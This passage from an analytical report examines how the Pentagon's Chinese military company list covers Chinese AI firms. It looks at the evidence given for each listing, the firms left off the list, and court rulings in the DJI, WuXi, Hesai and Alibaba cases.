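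The original 2021 law was narrower. Apart from military-civil fusion contributors, it covered only companies that the PLA or other bodies under the Central Military Commission owned or controlled, or that acted for them. In December 2024 Congress made affiliation a further ground for coverage, defining it as "close formal or informal association", and added MIIT and SASAC to the list of state bodies.

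The appeals judge Garcia (2026) explained in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that Congress also widened the contributor category. It now includes companies affiliated with SASAC or the PLA, and companies the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers in specialised markets. In return, the Pentagon must publish its reasons for each company on the public list.

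Affiliation matters most for AI companies, because hardly any of them belong to the PLA. A company can now count as a "Chinese military company" because of a close, informal association with the ministry that regulates its industry, so the label alone is poor evidence that the company does military work.

### The reasons published in June 2026

Many of the 188 names on the June 2026 list are subsidiaries. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives 80 companies their own entries, usually with one or two sentences of reasons. Only 24 of the 80 entries state a tie to the PLA. The drone maker DJI would be a 25th, because its entry states a tie to the People's Armed Police, which the law counts as part of the PLA.

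The entries for the best-known AI companies differ considerably. The table also includes JOUAV, a drone maker, for comparison.

| Company | Stated ties to other state bodies | Stated tie to the PLA | Named as a military-civil fusion contributor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime | SASAC (indirect), MIIT | None | Yes |
| Huawei | SASAC (indirect), MIIT (direct) | None | No |
| CloudWalk | SASAC (indirect, including ownership) | None | Yes |
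| Tencent | None | Indirect | No |
| Yitu | SASAC (indirect, including ownership), MIIT and SASTIND (both indirect) | Indirect | No |
| JOUAV | MIIT (direct) | Direct | Yes |

The Pentagon doesn't describe Alibaba's or Baidu's affiliations any further. Its reasons for listing JOUAV are much stronger, and JOUAV's 12 contracts in the CSET data support them. The contributor label is also a poor guide to military ties, since Alibaba has it with no stated tie to the PLA and Tencent doesn't, despite a stated tie.

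The government's published reasons sometimes leave out better evidence. Unitree's robot dog carried a rifle in a PLA exercise, but the Department of Defense cites indirect state ownership and the company's status as a "Little Giant", an official title for promising smaller companies that thousands of firms hold.

Supporters of the list can reply that MIIT oversees SASTIND and the Seven Sons of National Defence, so a close association with it could involve weapons research. But MIIT also licenses telecoms and internet services, so every large internet company has to deal with it. The Pentagon named SASTIND in its reasons for listing Yitu and the server maker Inspur, but not in its reasons for Alibaba or Baidu. Its public case against those two therefore doesn't seem to rest on the ministry's defence role.

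Another reply is that the best evidence may be secret. The Pentagon also gives Congress a classified version of the list, and in DJI's case it blacked out its entire explanation of how the company contributes to China's defence industry. It may well have similar material on Alibaba or Baidu. But nobody outside the government can assess it, and a one-line reason doesn't show that it exists.

Disagreements within the US government also seem to affect which companies are on the list. The Pentagon withdrew the February version because that version had dropped two memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). Both are on the June list.

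### Which AI developers are missing

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, three of China's best-known model developers, are not on the public list, and neither is iFlytek. DeepSeek's omission is the most surprising, because Moolenaar and colleagues had asked the Pentagon to add it six months earlier.

One possible explanation is that the Pentagon can list only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. Americans can use DeepSeek's chatbot online, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon would count that as operating there "indirectly". Officials may also have lacked evidence or not looked for it. When DJI complained that the Pentagon had not listed similar companies, Garcia held that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every comparable company before listing one. A company's absence from the list is therefore only weak evidence that it has no military ties.

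### Surveillance or military work?

Some of the other US blacklistings that people cite as proof of military-civil fusion have little to do with the PLA. The Commerce Department put iFlytek, SenseTime and Yitu on the Entity List in October 2019, saying they had taken part in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In December 2021 the Treasury banned Americans from investing in SenseTime, citing facial recognition software that could pick out Uighurs. The Treasury's list is named after China's "military-industrial complex", but it covers surveillance technology as well as defence.

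These cases show that some AI companies have been willing to work for the state's security agencies, which gives some support to the idea that the state can get help from companies when it wants it. But the companies were selling surveillance products to those agencies, and the cases don't show that they shared technology with the army.

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. This is the clearest official accusation against a developer of large models, but the department named no contract, product or military unit. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

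The US government's lists are inconsistent. The Commerce Department gave a military reason for adding Zhipu to its Entity List, but Zhipu isn't on the Pentagon's public list. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list, but the Pentagon cited no military body in its reasons. This is partly because the lists are based on different laws, and the Entity List, unlike the Pentagon's, can include companies that don't operate in the United States.

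### How strong is the evidence on each company?

The evidence is strongest for iFlytek Digital, because the CSET data records 20 contracts actually awarded to it. It is somewhat weaker for iFlytek itself, because the contracts belong to iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to it. Still, of the AI developers considered here, iFlytek has the clearest link to military buyers, and it isn't on the Pentagon's public list.

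The best evidence on Baidu is its joint laboratory with CETC. Baidu must have known that the work was military, because the laboratory's focus was command and control. But the agreement dates from 2018 and doesn't show that Baidu delivered a working system or that the laboratory is still active. There is good evidence that Baidu agreed to do military work, but much weaker evidence that it does any now.

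The laboratory might explain Baidu's "indirect" affiliation with SASAC, since SASAC owns CETC. If so, the Pentagon could have made a much more convincing case by mentioning the laboratory.

The accusations against Alibaba are more serious, but there is less public evidence for them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA customer data and technical support for operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper could not verify the allegations, and Alibaba said they were false. The Pentagon did not mention them in the reasons it gave seven months later.

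Alibaba has also said that the Pentagon's findings "have no basis in fact or law" and that none of its directors has a military affiliation (Stempel and Chiacu, 2026). These statements give little information about what its cloud or AI divisions sell, and a company fighting a blacklist would be expected to deny the findings. Alibaba may work for the PLA, but the public evidence does not prove it.

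Tencent's case is harder to assess. The Pentagon alleges an indirect affiliation with the PLA, which is more relevant than a tie to a civilian ministry, but it doesn't say what the affiliation is.

The allegations against DeepSeek need more care because the PLA can use DeepSeek's models without the company's help. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and other defence bodies, and that it had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the procurement data.

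The number of mentions is weak evidence against DeepSeek. A PLA unit that wants software built on a DeepSeek model will name DeepSeek in its request, even if a contractor such as 100 Trust does the work without the lab's knowledge.

Technology services to PLA institutions would be much stronger evidence, because they would require DeepSeek's cooperation. But the official's public remarks didn't identify a contract or an institution. DeepSeek could also be helping a contractor privately, which published tenders might never show. So the PLA's interest in DeepSeek's models is well documented, but help from DeepSeek itself remains an allegation.

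### What happened when companies sued

Judges in these cases check whether the Pentagon followed a fair procedure and whether its evidence supports its reasons, so a company can win and still have military ties. They also give it a great deal of leeway on national security, so a defeat for the Pentagon suggests that its work was poor.

The phone maker Xiaomi won an early case under the law that preceded section 1260H. A judge blocked its listing in March 2021, three days before a ban on investment in the company was due to begin, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Pentagon had based the listing partly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. It dropped the listing two months after the ruling.

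The most revealing ruling concerns WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company that the Pentagon added to its list in June 2026. The Pentagon gave a one-sentence public reason, much like those for the AI companies. WuXi sued, and the Pentagon had to produce the internal report behind that sentence. In August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Pentagon had probably misread the evidence on all three of the report's grounds.

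WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the portfolio of a fund linked to a state-owned aircraft maker. The Pentagon wrongly claimed that the fund held 5.32% of WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund held about 0.001% of the company.

The other two grounds were affiliations with SASTIND and the PLA. The Pentagon said WuXi had carried out drug studies with universities under SASTIND's supervision and with a PLA hospital. The source it cited listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory and mostly named global drug companies as the applicants. Novo Nordisk was the applicant for the study at the PLA hospital. The source also named the University of Michigan as the applicant for another study, and the judge pointed out that the Pentagon's logic would make the university a Chinese military company too.

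The judge also doubted that the law covers "indirect" affiliation, but did not decide the point. The question matters for AI companies because the only reason the Pentagon gave for listing Tencent was an indirect affiliation with the PLA.

The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November "without prejudice to relisting", according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. One bad report doesn't prove that the reports on Alibaba or Baidu are equally bad. Companies are also more likely to sue when the case against them is weak, so the Pentagon's record in court probably makes the whole list look worse than it is. The list also includes CETC and the other state-owned arms makers, whose ties to the military are hardly in doubt.

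DJI had less success. On 14 August a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's finding that DJI knowingly receives state help through China's military planning apparatus. The evidence was that a planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. The agency also does economic planning for defence mobilisation. DJI argued that Volkswagen and Nissan had this status too. The finding is about what DJI receives from the state, and doesn't show that the company supplies the PLA.

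The Pentagon had also found that DJI "contributes" to the defence industry, but had blacked out its explanation for that finding. A lower court had upheld the finding without reading the classified text, relying instead on arguments from the government's lawyers. Garcia sent the question back to the lower court, which may now read the classified version.

The appeals court left open whether the law requires a separate contribution, because both sides had assumed that it did. If affiliation with MIIT is enough, the Pentagon doesn't have to show that Alibaba or Baidu has done anything for the defence industry. The published reasons don't include a separate contribution, so if the law requires one, the Pentagon would have to rely on the companies' indirect affiliation with SASAC, the kind of tie that the judge in the WuXi case questioned.

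Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won on procedural grounds four days after the DJI ruling. Under *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the Pentagon must tell a company about a planned listing, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the decision becomes final. The Pentagon had done none of this when it relisted Hesai in October 2024. The court didn't rule on whether the evidence against Hesai was sound, and it left the listing in place.

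DJI's similar complaint had failed because its lawyers relied on lost business, whereas Hesai's lawyers pointed to the government contracts and funding that the law denies to listed companies. Both companies were still on the list later that month, according to *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), an interview with their lawyers. Hesai's lawyer had argued that the government's reading of the law could cover almost any technology company operating in China, including American ones.

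Alibaba sued in California on 23 June 2026, arguing that the Pentagon's findings are unsupported, that the law is too vague and that the company had no fair chance to respond. Its only victory so far came on 26 October, when a judge blocked a rule that stops the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). Alibaba stayed on the list, and the court will rule on the listing separately.

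The Pentagon gave Alibaba's lawyers its record of the decision in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. A ruling on that record could establish what the Pentagon means when it calls an AI company an affiliate of MIIT.
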